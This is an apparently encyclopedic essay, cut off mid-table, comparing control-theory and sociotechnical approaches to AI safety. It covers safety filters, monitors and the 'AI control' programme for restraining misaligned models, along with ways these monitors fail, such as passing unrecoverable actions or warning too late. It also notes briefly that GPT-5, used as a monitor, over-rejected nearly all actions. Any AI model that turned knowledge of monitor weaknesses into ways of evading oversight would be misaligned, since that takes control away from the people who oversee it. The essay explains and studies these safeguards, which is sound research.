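# Engineering and sociotechnical approaches to controlling and designing AI

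## Two ways of describing an AI system

People who try to make artificial intelligence safe describe the task in two main ways. The engineering framing treats safety as a technical problem of specifying how a system should behave, measuring how it does behave, and correcting the difference. It draws on control theory, the mathematics of holding machines and processes at a desired state. The sociotechnical framing treats safety as a property of technology, people, organisations and rules acting together, so a well-made program can still do harm in a badly arranged workplace. This framing grew out of studies of British coal miners around 1950. The two overlap a good deal, and the coal researchers were interested in self-regulation, which is a control engineering idea.

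If a hospital installs a program to sort patients as they arrive at the emergency department, an engineer would describe the program by its inputs and outputs. For each patient, it takes in age, heart rate, blood pressure, temperature and a nurse's short typed note, and it produces an urgency score from 0 to 100. Scores above 60 count as urgent. Suppose 4,000 people arrive in a month and 200 of them turn out to need urgent treatment. The program marks 190 of those 200 as urgent, missing 10 (5%), and wrongly marks 600 of the other 3,800. The engineer can reduce the misses by lowering the cut-off to 50. The program then misses 4 patients (2%) and raises 1,100 false alarms.

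A sociotechnical researcher would look at how the new cut-off affects the department. A nurse has to check every patient marked urgent, so the change adds 506 six-minute checks a month, or about fifty hours of nursing time. The hospital must either pay for those hours or take them from other patients, in which case someone whom the program scored correctly may get worse unnoticed in the waiting room. The researcher would also ask who is legally responsible when a nurse overrules a score and the patient dies, since nurses who carry that risk alone will probably stop overruling. The purchase contract matters too, because a hospital that chose the program for its price and advertised accuracy may discover that only the vendor can change the cut-off.

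The engineer is right that the program's miss rate fell from 5% to 2%, but the hospital could still have failed more patients than before.

### The control loop

Both descriptions fit the same diagram. A control loop is a cycle in which a controller acts on a process, observes the result and adjusts its next action. The usual small example is a household thermostat. The owner sets a target, say 20 °C, and a sensor measures the air. The controller then subtracts one from the other:

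error = target − measured temperature

The controller switches the heater on if the error rises above half a degree and off if it falls below minus half a degree. The room is the controlled process, the thing the controller acts on. An open window is a disturbance, an outside influence on the room that the controller does not control. The thermostat needs no information about the window, because when the room cools, the error grows and the heater comes on. Engineers call this negative feedback because the action opposes the error.

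A thermostat can fail to control a room's temperature even when every part of it works. If the sensor hangs above a radiator, it will read 20 °C while the far side of the room is at 16 °C. The thermostat keeps the measurement at the target, but it keeps the room there only as far as the measurement represents the room. Delay can also cause failure. If the reading arrives twenty minutes late, the heater keeps running after the room is warm and stays off after the room has cooled, so the temperature swings past the target in both directions.

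In the engineer's account, the hospital program is the controlled process, the monthly error count is the sensor, the engineer is the controller, and a winter flu outbreak is a disturbance. The sociotechnical researcher also includes the nurses, the waiting room and the contract in the controlled process, and counts the manager who sets the rota, the hospital's insurer and the vendor as controllers too. Much of the disagreement between the two framings is about where to draw the system boundary, which separates what an analysis models from what it takes as given.

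### Wiener and the purpose put into the machine

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied the control loop well beyond engineering. During the Second World War he devised a method for fire control, the aiming of guns, and afterwards he worked on biology with the Mexican physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. This work led to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. The name comes from the Greek word for steersman.

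In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the common belief that a machine can do only what its makers put into it and therefore stays under their command. His evidence was a checkers program. Its programmer supplied the factors to consider, such as the value and mobility of the pieces, and the program used the record of past games to work out which weighting of those factors went with winning. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer.

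In his argument about danger, Wiener treats the human supervisor as another controller in a loop, who needs information in time to act on it. He compares the supervisor to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but send back no information about the body's position, so the patient cannot stand. Similarly, a supervisor with a working off switch may not know when to use it until it is too late. A bottle factory programmed for maximum production can bankrupt its owner with unsaleable stock before the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. This can happen even if the machinery is not especially fast, because the owner's information arrives slowly.

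In the article's best-known line, Wiener therefore calls for making certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is one that "we really desire". His warning is limited to machines whose action is so fast and irrevocable that nobody has the data to step in before it is over. Where people can see what is happening and interrupt, a wrong purpose does much less harm. For example, an owner who sets the thermostat to 30 °C by mistake will notice within the hour. So on Wiener's argument, designers can either get the purpose right in advance or keep the process slow and visible enough for people to correct it.

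In *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, Elkus (2019) observes that each generation since the 1940s has rediscovered the control problem and proposed much the same solution, which is to find better ways to specify what a machine should do and predict what could go wrong. Elkus notes that Wiener's favourite fable, about a sorcerer's apprentice who cannot stop an enchanted broom, takes the designer's point of view. Elkus compares it with a story about a teenager with an old laptop who cannot afford commercial security software and has no time to learn the free kind. Intruders end up recording her through the laptop's camera and microphone. No designer had lost control of anything in this case, but the security industry had designed its tools for armies and large organisations rather than for people like her.

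Wiener recognized this side of the matter. In a passage that appears in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he called the moral position of those who had helped to found the field "not very comfortable", because they could only hand their work over to the world of Belsen and Hiroshima. But he did not define the "we" in his famous sentence, and much of the sociotechnical literature is a debate over who belongs in it.

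### What happened in the coal mines

The word "sociotechnical" comes from the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London, whose founders had developed group therapy for soldiers damaged by the war and wanted to apply it to industry. In 1949 the institute was studying the newly nationalised coal industry. Trist (1981) recalled in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* that output was not keeping pace with mechanisation, men were leaving for the factories, and absence averaged 20%.

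Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, published the founding study in 1951. Before mechanisation, small groups of miners were responsible for the whole cycle of getting coal and largely managed themselves. Machinery allowed forty or fifty men, spread over three shifts, to work a single long face, the "longwall". Managers gave each man a single task and left coordination to supervisors, who became coercive. The machines worked, but the men had lost the groups through which they used to regulate the job.

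At his old colliery in South Yorkshire, Bamforth had also found miners on a new seam, the Haighmoor, who had rebuilt such groups around modern equipment. They swapped roles and shifts among themselves with very little supervision. Absence was low, accidents were rare and output was high. The regional board of the National Coal Board did not want attention drawn to this because it feared that more autonomous groups would shift power. It stopped the research and objected to any mention of the Haighmoor in the 1951 paper, which therefore covered only the conventional longwall.

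Better measurements came later from the Durham coalfield. *Alternative Work Organizations*, which Trist, Higgin and colleagues revised from chapters of their 1963 book, compares two longwall panels in the same seam with the same cutting technology. On the conventional panel, 38 men worked in 14 groups, each with its own task and pay. On the "composite" panel, 41 men worked as a single team, split one pay packet equally and rotated through tasks as they saw fit.

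| | Conventional panel | Composite panel |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts lost to absence | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Work cycles running late | 69% | 5% |
| Weeks before failing to complete a cycle | 12 | 65 |
| Output as a share of estimated potential | 78% | 95% |

Trist and colleagues attributed the difference to splitting the conventional panel into single-task groups, each paid only for its own task. The men who cut under the coal were paid by the yard and did not mind leaving some of it for the next shift to dig out. The men who shovelled were paid by the ton and took little care over how their roof supports would hinder whoever came after them. About a quarter of all time at the face went on work that one group had made for another, and nobody objected because the extra work was also paid. Although each group met its own target, the panel as a whole ran late more often than not. Managers could do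 little about it because the lowest-ranking official responsible for the entire cycle was three ranks above the coal face, too far away for immediate control. On the composite panel, the team saw a delay as it arose and dealt with it on the spot. In Wiener's terms, information about the delay reached the people who could act on it while it was still useful.

The comparison covers one panel of each kind, and Trist and colleagues claim only to have found the direction of the effect, not its exact size. The two panels also differed in both pay and organisation, so we can't tell from the figures how much each contributed. A comparison of two composite panels under the same pay agreement helps a little. They worked side by side, but one rotated workers between jobs much more. That panel got 2 to 3 percentage points more of the available coal and had an absence rate of 8%, against 10% for the other.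 Rotation seems to have helped, but by far less than the gaps in the table.

Trist concluded from the coal studies that designers should look for the best match between the technical system and the social one. The usual practice was to choose the machinery and then fit an organisation around it. Mumford (2006), in *The story of socio-technical design*, describes this principle, later called joint optimisation, as giving the two sides equal weight wherever possible, with the workers themselves defining what they need. There is no formula for doing this, and people have read the principle in many ways, but some of the rules that followed are quite precise. Albert Cherns, an associate of the institute, held that a work group should correct deviations as near as possible to where they arise, and that information should go first to the people who must act on it. In control engineering terms, both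 rules keep the feedback loop short.

### Better design and the question of power

Two later traditions use the word "sociotechnical" with different aims. Work designers and systems engineers want systems that function better for the people in them. Mumford, for example, spent the 1970s helping clerical staff reorganise their own work around new computers. Practitioners of system safety, an engineering discipline that treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its management and operators, have a similar practical aim. Scholars in science and technology studies, the field that examines how societies shape knowledge and machines and how machines shape societies, also ask who holds power over a technology and who got to define the problem it solves.

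At the imaginary hospital, a work designer would involve the nurses in choosing the cut-off and send them the monthly error count before management saw it. A scholar of science and technology studies might ask who decided to treat the crowded waiting room as a sorting problem, when the hospital could have hired more nurses.

In *AI Development for the Public Interest*, Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) examine three branches of AI research. The main concern is extinction in AI safety, unequal treatment in fair machine learning, and accidents in the design of autonomous machines that operate around people. Engineers in the last branch often model a person as a disturbance, an outside influence that the system must compensate for. A self-driving car changing lanes plans around what other drivers will probably do. If they do something else, it can fall back on a safety filter, which replaces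 any action that would make a later crash unavoidable. Andrus and colleagues don't dispute the mathematics, but they object that researchers in each branch assume a clear gap between a social problem and a technical remedy, then try to close it without examining how it was defined. Their criticism builds on an existing list of "abstraction traps", errors that researchers make when they separate a technical problem from its social setting.

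The history of the work-design movement gives this criticism some support, because good results were not enough to sustain designs that moved authority down the hierarchy. The National Coal Board did not dispute the results that the Tavistock researchers reported from Durham, but it had other priorities and let the matter drop. At a textile mill in Ahmedabad, India, self-managing groups of weavers did better than anyone had expected, yet other mills did not copy them. A union leader told Trist years later that the owners had not wanted to share power. Mumford concludes that few of the companies that tried such methods had long-term success with them, and that in the 1980s and 1990s most gave way to cost-cutting and lean production.

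Explanations based on power can also be wrong. In a famous story, Robert Moses, who planned much of New York's road system, ordered low bridges on the roads to the Long Island beaches so that buses carrying poor and Black passengers could not pass beneath them. Elkus notes that later work discredited the story, though not the evidence of Moses's prejudice. Elkus connects the mistake to the political theorist Langdon Winner's objection that knowing who designed a technology, and why, is not enough to establish its effects, which need to be studied separately.

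### Three meanings of "control"

Writers on AI use the word "control" for three things, often without saying which. The first is mathematical regulation, which means holding a measured quantity near a target despite disturbances, as a thermostat does with temperature. The second is a research programme called "AI control", which aims to stop a model from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. The third is human or political authority, the power of particular people to decide whether to build a machine, what to use it for and when to switch it off.

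Regulation and authority can each exist without the other. The hospital's program might hold its miss rate at 2% month after month while nurses and patients have no say in its use. Conversely, a legislature might have full legal power over a system whose behaviour its makers cannot predict. A version of the first case occurred in the coal industry. In *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working in the British Coal Mining Industry*, Allsop and Wray analyse the miners' self-managing groups in terms of who held the balance of power at work and so could set its terms. They found that the miners kept their autonomy through new payment systems and several generations of machinery, but lost it when full automation brought surveillance systems that let managers see the work as it happened.

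## How control theory models an AI system and keeps it safe

Control engineers who work on AI safety start from regulation, the kind of control a thermostat uses to hold a room near a set temperature, but their controllers must keep a system out of unsafe situations altogether, whatever else it is doing. Engineers developed the mathematics for aircraft, robots and self-driving cars, and have more recently begun applying it to language models, the programs behind chatbots. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) traces the connection between control theory and language models back to Wiener's cybernetics and finds that work on it has accelerated since 2023.

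### States, actions and failure

The standard example is a car. Suppose it travels at a constant 10 metres per second, cannot brake, and chooses every half second whether to steer left, steer right or go straight. Its tightest turn has a radius of 12 metres. The state is everything that affects what happens next, which here means the car's position and heading. An action is a steering choice. The dynamics are the rule that gives the next state from the present state and the action, which for this car is simple geometry. The failure set contains every state the designers count as a failure, such as hitting an obstacle or leaving the road. The margin to failure, written ℓ(s), measures how far a state s is from the failure set. For the car, it is the distance in metres to the nearest obstacle or road edge, and it turns negative once the car has hit something.

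A state can have a comfortable margin and still be hopeless. If the car is heading straight at a long wall 10 metres away, its margin is 10 metres, but it needs 12 metres to turn parallel to the wall. It will crash whatever it does. Control engineers therefore use a second quantity, the safety value function:

V(z) = max over policies of [ min over time of ℓ(s) ]

Here z is the controller's information about the state, and a policy is a rule that picks an action in every situation. Following a policy indefinitely produces some smallest margin along the way, and V is the highest such margin that any policy can achieve. If V is negative, no policy avoids failure. The safe set consists of the states where V is at least zero.

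The safety value function takes a minimum where most machine learning would use a sum. When a program maximises its total reward, many good moments can outweigh one disaster. The minimum depends only on the worst moment, so good moments cannot make up for a crash.

The same mathematics applies to decisions that don't involve motion. For example, suppose a shopping assistant must keep an order within $40. The cart holds items at $30, $25, $20 and $15, totaling $90, and the shop allows only two more removals before checkout. Being over budget before checkout does no harm, so the margin is $40 minus the total at checkout.

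| First item removed | Total after that removal | Lowest possible total at checkout | Value of the resulting state |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $60 | $35 | +$5 |
| $25 | $65 | $35 | +$5 |
| $20 | $70 | $40 | $0 |
| $15 | $75 | $45 | −$5 |

Removing the $15 item first makes failure unavoidable. The assistant has one removal left, and even if it takes out the $30 item, the order still costs $45. A check of only the next step would miss this, because none of the four choices causes an immediate failure and all of them lower the total.

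Engineers find such values by working backwards. They calculate the margin of every possible cart at checkout, then the best choice with one removal left, then the best choice with two. The value of a state is the best score among its available actions, and an action's score is the smaller of the next state's margin and the next state's value. This calculation is easy for four items but impossible for a language model, which could face more texts than anyone could list, so researchers train a neural network to estimate the values.

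### The safety filter

A safety filter applies the value function while a system is running. It has three parts. The monitor scores each proposed action by the value of the situation that would follow. The fallback policy supplies actions meant to avoid failure. The intervention rule decides which action goes ahead. In the simplest version, the proposed action proceeds if its score is above zero, and otherwise the fallback action replaces it.

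If the shopping assistant proposes removing the $15 item, the monitor returns −5 and the filter removes the $30 item instead. Removing the $20 item scores zero and is safe, because the order can still come to exactly $40, but a switch that requires a score above zero replaces that choice too.

An ideal filter interferes as little as possible, overriding the system only at the last moment when the fallback would still work. It doesn't require information about how the system chose an action, so engineers can put one around a program that nobody fully understands. But waiting that long leaves little room for a mistake by the monitor.

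Most guardrails for language models are simpler: a classifier checks the model's text and blocks it if it looks harmful. In control terms, this is a monitor whose fallback policy is to do nothing. That works well when someone asks for bomb-making instructions, but not when a car is approaching an obstacle at 10 metres per second, because the car will hit the obstacle unless something steers it away.

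### Testing a filter on language models

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, built a safety filter for AI agents, which are language models that take actions as well as write text. They defined failure by outcomes, such as a collision or an overspent budget, rather than by whether the text looked dangerous. The filter is a small Llama model with one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. It reads a written description of the situation and estimates the value of each possible response. Training it by trial and error in simulators took 66 to 150 hours on a single graphics card for each task.

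Repeated updates with the exact value equation do not necessarily converge, so the researchers ensured convergence during training by giving slightly less weight to the distant future. They also had to keep the text intelligible, because a language model trained on a safety score alone tends to drift into gibberish. The usual remedy is a penalty for straying from the original model, but this would have changed the scores, and the filter needs a score below zero to mean "unsafe". Instead, they limited the choice of words to those that were already plausible under the original model.

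In the first experiment, a simulated car had to pass two round obstacles and reach the far end of a track. Each guardrail drove the car by itself. Pandya and colleagues compared theirs with a "privileged" filter that received the car's exact state as numbers, and with general-purpose models that had no special training for the task. They also trained two versions of a "myopic" guardrail, which learned from judgements of individual answers. In one, the judge had access to the privileged filter's choice. In the other, which was more realistic, a language model judged whether the action would keep the car safe.

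| Guardrail | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged filter | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Myopic, judge knows the right answer | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| Pandya and colleagues' filter | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Myopic, language model as judge | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.4% | 70.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.8% | 76.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 22.3% | 72.5% |

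The filter came within eight percentage points of the privileged one, although it worked only from text. The two myopic results help explain why. Learning from one answer at a time worked well when the judge had access to the long-term consequences, and poorly when it had to estimate them. Even the privileged filter failed in 13.2% of runs, probably in part because some starting positions were outside the safe set.

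The monitor was less impressive than the driving. It correctly passed 99% of the actions from which its fallback policy could recover, but it also passed 44% of those from which the fallback could not, a serious weakness in a device that is supposed to step in at the last moment. It overestimated how often the fallback could rescue the car. GPT-5 caught 92% of the unrecoverable actions, but only because it rejected nearly everything, including 94% of the actions that a good driver could have recovered from, so it was not a good monitor either.

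Pandya and colleagues then used the filter as intended, to supervise three other language models of increasing size while they drove. They compared it with a common flag-and-block monitor, trained to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. This monitor had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended when it raised an alarm, which a real drive cannot do. Cars reached the goal no more often with the monitor than without supervision. Pairing it with the myopic driver that had reached 81.9% on its own barely helped, because the monitor detected a crash only one step ahead, when it was often too late for any driver to avoid it. The new filter had the highest success rate with all three models, because its monitor and fallback policy had been trained together and it handed over control while recovery was still possible.

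The shopping experiment resembled the $40 example. The cart could hold up to ten items, of which the agent could remove at most five, and the budget was $50. The test used only eight carts. The filter succeeded on seven (87.5%), while untrained Llama models succeeded on four or five (50% to 62.5%). GPT-4o also succeeded on seven, without any training for the task.

In the third experiment, the filter had no direct control and could only give written advice to a driver, played by another language model. Pandya and colleagues gave the filter the correct steering choice, so the experiment tested its persuasion rather than its judgement. One version of the driver had no particular personality. The other followed advice only if it sounded urgent, and otherwise did something different from what it was told. With advice at every step, the ordinary driver succeeded 84.9% of the time, compared with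 82.4% when the advice came from the same model before safety training. The driver who needed urgency improved from 42.9% to 53.3%. When the filter gave advice only if it detected danger, the ordinary driver succeeded 64.2% of the time, up from 44.9% with no advice, and the other driver improved from 26.4% to 41.6%. The filter had learned to stress the danger and put its instruction in capital letters. But the second driver still failed in 46.5% of runs with advice at every step and 57.1% with advice only at moments of danger, even though the filter had the correct choice and its instructions stated that urgency was required.

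All these models are now old, and GPT-5 ran with minimal thinking. Current models would probably do much better at the driving questions without special training, as GPT-4o already did at shopping. The finding about timing should last longer, because a monitor that looks only one step ahead will warn too late, however capable its model, unless someone prompts it to look further.

### Adding the person to the dynamics

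In the advice experiment, whether the car crashed depended on how the driver interpreted the advice. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, had already proposed a general model of this, whose state has three components: the condition of the outside world, the AI's internal representation of the interaction, and the person's own beliefs and intentions. All three change during the interaction. For example, a chatbot's message can change what a person believes, and therefore what they do, which changes the world and the person's next message to the chatbot.

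Bajcsy and Fisac distinguish a person's values from their needs. Values are things the person wants more of, and an AI can trade one against another. Needs, such as avoiding injury or financial ruin, are requirements the AI must never violate. Safety means that the person's critical needs are met at all times, so the failure set consists of the states in which any of them is unmet. These include internal states of the person as well as states of the outside world, because psychological harm also counts as a failure.

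Their example is a child who asks a chatbot how to make a snack. Telling the child to put the food in a bowl is harmless in itself. But the child may choose a metal bowl and put it in the microwave two messages later. The AI cannot know which bowl the child will pick, so it should plan for the worst choice that the child could plausibly make and ask for a microwave-safe bowl at the start. In the mathematics, this adds an imaginary opponent to the value function:

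V(z) = max over AI policies of [ min over human policies of ( min over time of ℓ(z) ) ]

The AI chooses its policy to keep the margin as large as possible, and the opponent chooses the human behaviour that makes it smallest. Designers have to limit what the opponent may do. If the opponent can choose any human action, the AI must guard against a user who deliberately puts metal in the microwave after a warning, and it would become too cautious to be useful. If the limits are too tight, the AI will have no plan for real people who behave outside them. Aviation engineers face the same choice when they analyse collision avoidance and limit how hard each aircraft can climb or turn, but it is harder to set such limits for people.

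With such limits in place, Bajcsy and Fisac prove that, under three conditions, the filter keeps the AI out of its failure set forever, whatever the underlying model proposes. The interaction must start in a state from which the fallback policy can maintain safety, the monitor must correctly predict whether the fallback will succeed, and the person's actions must stay within the assumed limits. The fallback policy need not be especially good, but a poor one makes the filter step in more often and confines the interaction to a smaller range of situations.

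The theorem covers the failure set as the AI infers it, which may differ from what has happened to the person. Bajcsy and Fisac give the example of a chatbot that makes a racist remark and does not detect the effect on the user. The interaction would count as free of failures under the theorem, even though the user had suffered one. The assumed limits on user behaviour matter just as much. The driver who does something different from what an adviser recommends falls outside most designers' idea of normal behaviour, and designers would have to observe real users to find out whether they stay within any assumed range.

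A model of how people's beliefs respond to messages could also be misused, for example by a company that wants to manipulate its customers. Bajcsy and Fisac reply that a safety filter considers every plausible reaction without estimating which is most likely, so it is less useful for manipulation. This is a fair defence of the filter, but a company could still use the same theory to build something else. For example, the capital letters in Pandya and colleagues' experiment were meant to keep a driver from crashing, but similar training could find the phrasing that best sells insurance.

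### Feedback inside the model

A safety filter acts on a model's outputs, but control theory also applies earlier, when developers train the model. In training on human feedback, people compare a model's answers and developers adjust the model towards the preferred ones. Nosrati and colleagues describe this as a control loop in which the model is the controlled process, the human ratings are the measurement, and the learning algorithm is the controller.

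Control theory can also apply to the calculations inside the model. A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which passes a list of numbers, the activations, to the next. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) explains that in a common type of network, each layer adds a small change to the activations it receives. A computer approximates a moving system in the same way, one short time step after another. The layers therefore correspond to time steps, and the network's weights correspond to the control input. Training such a network amounts to what engineers call open-loop control design, because the developers choose the whole sequence of inputs beforehand and the sequence does not change in response to measurements made along the way.

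Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) used the idea in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* to make language models less toxic without retraining them. Activation steering is an existing technique that starts with two sets of example texts, such as toxic and harmless ones. Researchers record the average activations that each set produces at every layer, then subtract the toxic average from the harmless one. Adding the difference to the model's activations during use pushes its output towards harmless text.

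Nguyen and colleagues showed that several popular versions of this technique are proportional controllers, which apply a correction in proportion to the present error. Such controllers have a well-known weakness. A heater whose power is proportional to the error gives no heat at all when a room is exactly at its target of 20 °C. On a cold day the room therefore settles somewhat below 20 °C, at the point where the remaining error produces just enough heat to replace what escapes. Engineers call the remaining gap a steady-state error. Their usual cure is a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which adds two more terms. In Nguyen and colleagues' version, the correction u at layer k depends on the error r, the gap between the two averages:

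u(k) = Kp · r(k) + Ki · [sum of r over earlier layers] + Kd · [r(k) − r(k−1)]

The three constants K set the strength of each term. The first term responds to the present error. The second adds up past errors, so a small error that persists leads to a growing correction. The third depends on how the error is changing and reduces the correction when the error is already shrinking, which limits overshoot. Suppose the error was 4 and 3 at two earlier layers and is now 2.5, with constants of 1, 0.1 and 0.1. The correction is 2.5 + 0.7 − 0.05 = 3.15, whereas a proportional controller would apply 2.5.

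On 1,000 prompts that tend to draw out offensive text, this method reduced the share of toxic output from 4.17% to 0.51% for the model Gemma2-2B, and from 5.80% to 0.72% for Llama3-8B. The best earlier methods had reached 0.68% and 1.21%, respectively. The improvement over those methods is within the variation between runs for Gemma2-2B, but is more convincing for Llama3-8B. General ability fell slightly, with scores on a broad knowledge test dropping from 53.1 to 51.3 for Gemma2-2B and from 65.3 to 64.5 for Llama3-8B.

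These rates come from an automatic toxicity classifier. When Nguyen and colleagues had another language model judge toxicity, the final rates were 2.90% and 4.36%, about six times as high. Toxicity fell steeply on both measures, but they give very different estimates of how much toxic text remains, a measurement problem like that of the thermostat above the radiator.

The feedback operates only while the researchers are calculating the corrections from their example texts. Once the model is in use, it adds the same corrections to every prompt, and nothing measures whether a particular answer is becoming toxic. The stability proofs apply to the gap between average activations, while the link between that gap and the text people read is an experimental finding.

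### What the guarantees depend on

The most ambitious proposal of this kind is Guaranteed Safe AI, which David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out in 2024. It has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which other people can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be absolute or may only limit the probability of harm. In both cases it depends on the world model, so if the model leaves something out, the system can still cause an accident even though the proof is correct.

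How useful any of these guarantees is outside the laboratory depends on four conditions. First, the designers must know the failure set. This is easy when the failure is a collision or an overspent budget. In the earlier hospital example, "the program misses an urgent patient" is also easy to write down, but "a patient gets worse in the waiting room because the nurses are busy with false alarms" will be in the failure set only if someone thought of it.

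These methods also need a simulator or world model. Pandya and colleagues could train their filter because their track had two fixed obstacles and exact rules of motion. Nobody has an equally good simulator of how nurses decide which alarms to trust, and Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that reliable simulators are still lacking for many of the tasks people want agents to do.

The controller must be able to observe the relevant state. In the driving test, the filter that used a written description did somewhat worse than the one that received the numbers directly, even though the description listed the car's position, its heading and the distance to each obstacle. In the hospital, the most important state may be the condition of a patient nobody has looked at for two hours.

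The specification must stay the same because each of Pandya and colleagues' filters learned the values for one definition of failure. If a shopper lowers their limit from $50 to $40, the failure set changes and the old values no longer apply. People's needs change often, and people may disagree about what the specification should include.

Control engineers are open about these conditions and reasonably argue that they aren't fatal, since every engineering guarantee rests on assumptions. Stating the maximum safe load of a bridge, for example, lets somebody put up a sign and weigh the lorries. Bajcsy and Fisac describe the ideal as an if–then certificate, under which a catastrophe can happen only if one of the listed assumptions fails. After an accident, investigators would then know where to look instead of having to start from nothing.

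But learned systems do not yet offer certificates of that strength. Pandya and colleagues give no formal guarantee for their filter, and Bajcsy and Fisac expect statistical assurances to be the best available for the foreseeable future. A statistical assurance might show, for example, that a filter fails in fewer than one in a thousand situations like those in the test. It does not cover rare events that were absent from the tests. An organisation also has to keep checking that the assumptions hold after the system goes into use.

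### Society as the tenth layer

Many of the missing conditions may lie outside the machine, and one response is to extend the control model to include them. *Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) proposes an "Alignment Control Stack" of ten layers, from computer chips to society. Perrier argues that AI safety research lacks both the formal methods common in control engineering and a shared map of where each safety measure acts. Network engineers have long used a similar stack so that people can work on one part of the internet without redesigning the rest.

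| Layer | Example of a measurement | Example of a control |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Physical infrastructure | Temperature, power use | Adjusting voltage and chip speed |
| 2. System software | Memory use | Limits on each program's resources |
| 3. AI framework | Size of training updates | Capping very large updates |
| 4. Model architecture | Number of parameters | Removing less important parts |
| 5. Training process | Error on new data | Choice of data and objective |
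| 6. Behavioural output | Accuracy, toxicity scores | Filtering outputs |
| 7. Interpretability | Effect of changing internal parts | Steering activations |
| 8. Preference and reward | Human ratings | Training on human feedback |
| 9. Multi-agent and social | Rates of cooperation | Communication rules, incentives |
| 10. Societal impact | Jobs lost, inequality, public trust | Laws, audits, public debate |

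The map helps show that a measure at one layer may not fix a problem at another. For example, Perrier notes that poor training data at layer 5 can undermine a sophisticated output filter at layer 6. The formal part of the argument covers much less of the stack, working through only one vertical connection in detail, between training and behaviour. In this toy model, each training step changes the weights by a chosen amount plus random noise, and the model's behaviour is a single score, such as toxicity, that depends linearly on the weights. Under those assumptions, a standard method from control theory estimates the hidden state from noisy scores and calculates the best correction. Real language models have billions of weights and are far from linear. Part of the calculation also penalises distance from an ideal set of weights, but a developer who already had those weights would not need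 the controller.

Perrier also models two interacting AI systems as players in a game, and gives the equations whose solution would be a stable pair of strategies. The framework is general and has no worked example, and Perrier concedes that the equations may be too hard to solve.

Perrier expects the objection that modern AI is too complex for control theory, and answers that much of the field was developed for uncertain systems and that an approximate model can still give useful bounds. This seems right for a layer whose main quantities someone can measure and influence. Another objection is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Perrier answers that robust control can account for the worst case, including attempts to game the objective. But robust methods protect only against errors within a range the designer has specified,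 and if the objective itself is wrong, a robust controller will pursue it more reliably.

Layer 10, society, has no equations. Perrier says its controls are mostly human ones, such as legislation, professional codes, public education and audits. Whether it helps to treat society as a layer depends on the quantity chosen. Carbon emissions work well because they can be measured at layer 10 and linked to power use measured at layer 1. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876,000 megawatt-hours. If its electricity produces 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, the centre is responsible for about 350,000 tonnes. An engineer who cuts power use by 10% at layer 1 can predict that emissions at layer 10 will fall by about 35,000 tonnes, and a regulator can check this against the electricity meter.

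Employment is harder to use as feedback. Statisticians can count jobs, but interest rates and trade also affect the total, so a developer cannot tell from a change in it what to alter in the training data. Public trust is harder still. Surveys can measure it, but it has no agreed target, since people ought to distrust a system that deserves distrust. Several of Perrier's other measurements at this layer, such as compliance rates and the adoption of guidelines, track the controllers' activity rather than whether anyone is better off. For quantities like these, the tenth layer only lists things to watch. To turn the list into a control loop, someone would have to choose a target, estimate how much a given rule or design change moves the measurement, and have the authority to make the change.

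## Where the boundary of the system is drawn

A safety analysis that covers only the machine can miss the nurses in the waiting room, but one that covers all of society includes more than anyone can measure, so every designer has to leave something out. Computer scientists call this abstraction and teach it at the start of an introductory course. For example, a programmer who wants a list of names in alphabetical order uses a ready-made sorting routine. The programmer has to know what goes in and what comes out, but not how the routine sorts. A faster routine can later replace the old one without changes to the programs that use it.

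Machine learning relies heavily on abstraction. For a learning algorithm, predicting which borrowers will default on a loan is the same task as predicting which patients will return to hospital. Each past case becomes a row of numbers with a yes or no at the end, and the algorithm searches for a rule that predicts the answer from the numbers. An improvement made for banks may therefore help hospitals too, but the rows contain very little about how a bank or a hospital works.

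In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Selbst, boyd and colleagues argue that researchers who try to make algorithms fair mislead themselves by drawing the system's boundary too narrowly. They see fairness as a property of whole systems, such as criminal justice and employment, rather than of the algorithms used within them. They belong to the field they criticise and consider most of its individual papers excellent on their own terms.

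### Three frames around one court tool

Selbst and colleagues' main example is a program that American courts use before trial. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home, pays bail or stays in jail. The program estimates the risk that the defendant will fail to appear in court, and in most places the judge receives its score as a recommendation. Selbst and colleagues describe three frames that a researcher could put around this program.

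The algorithmic frame is the narrowest. It contains the learning algorithm, and the researcher asks how accurately the resulting model predicts missed court dates, including for defendants not in the training data. Fairness has no definition in this frame, because the only aim is for the predictions to match the records.

In the data frame, researchers also examine the model's inputs and outputs. They can check whether the model makes more mistakes about Black defendants than about white ones, or correct training data that reflect past discrimination. Most research on fair machine learning uses this frame.

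The sociotechnical frame adds the judge and the court to the system, so the output is what happens to the defendant (release, bail or detention) instead of a score.

The choice of frame can matter a great deal. Suppose a tool recommends detention for 30% of the defendants in each of two groups, and the judge follows every recommendation to detain but overrides some recommendations to release.

| | Group A | Group B |
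|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Tool recommends detention | 300 | 300 |
| Tool recommends release | 700 | 700 |
| Judge overrides "release" | 35 (5%) | 105 (15%) |
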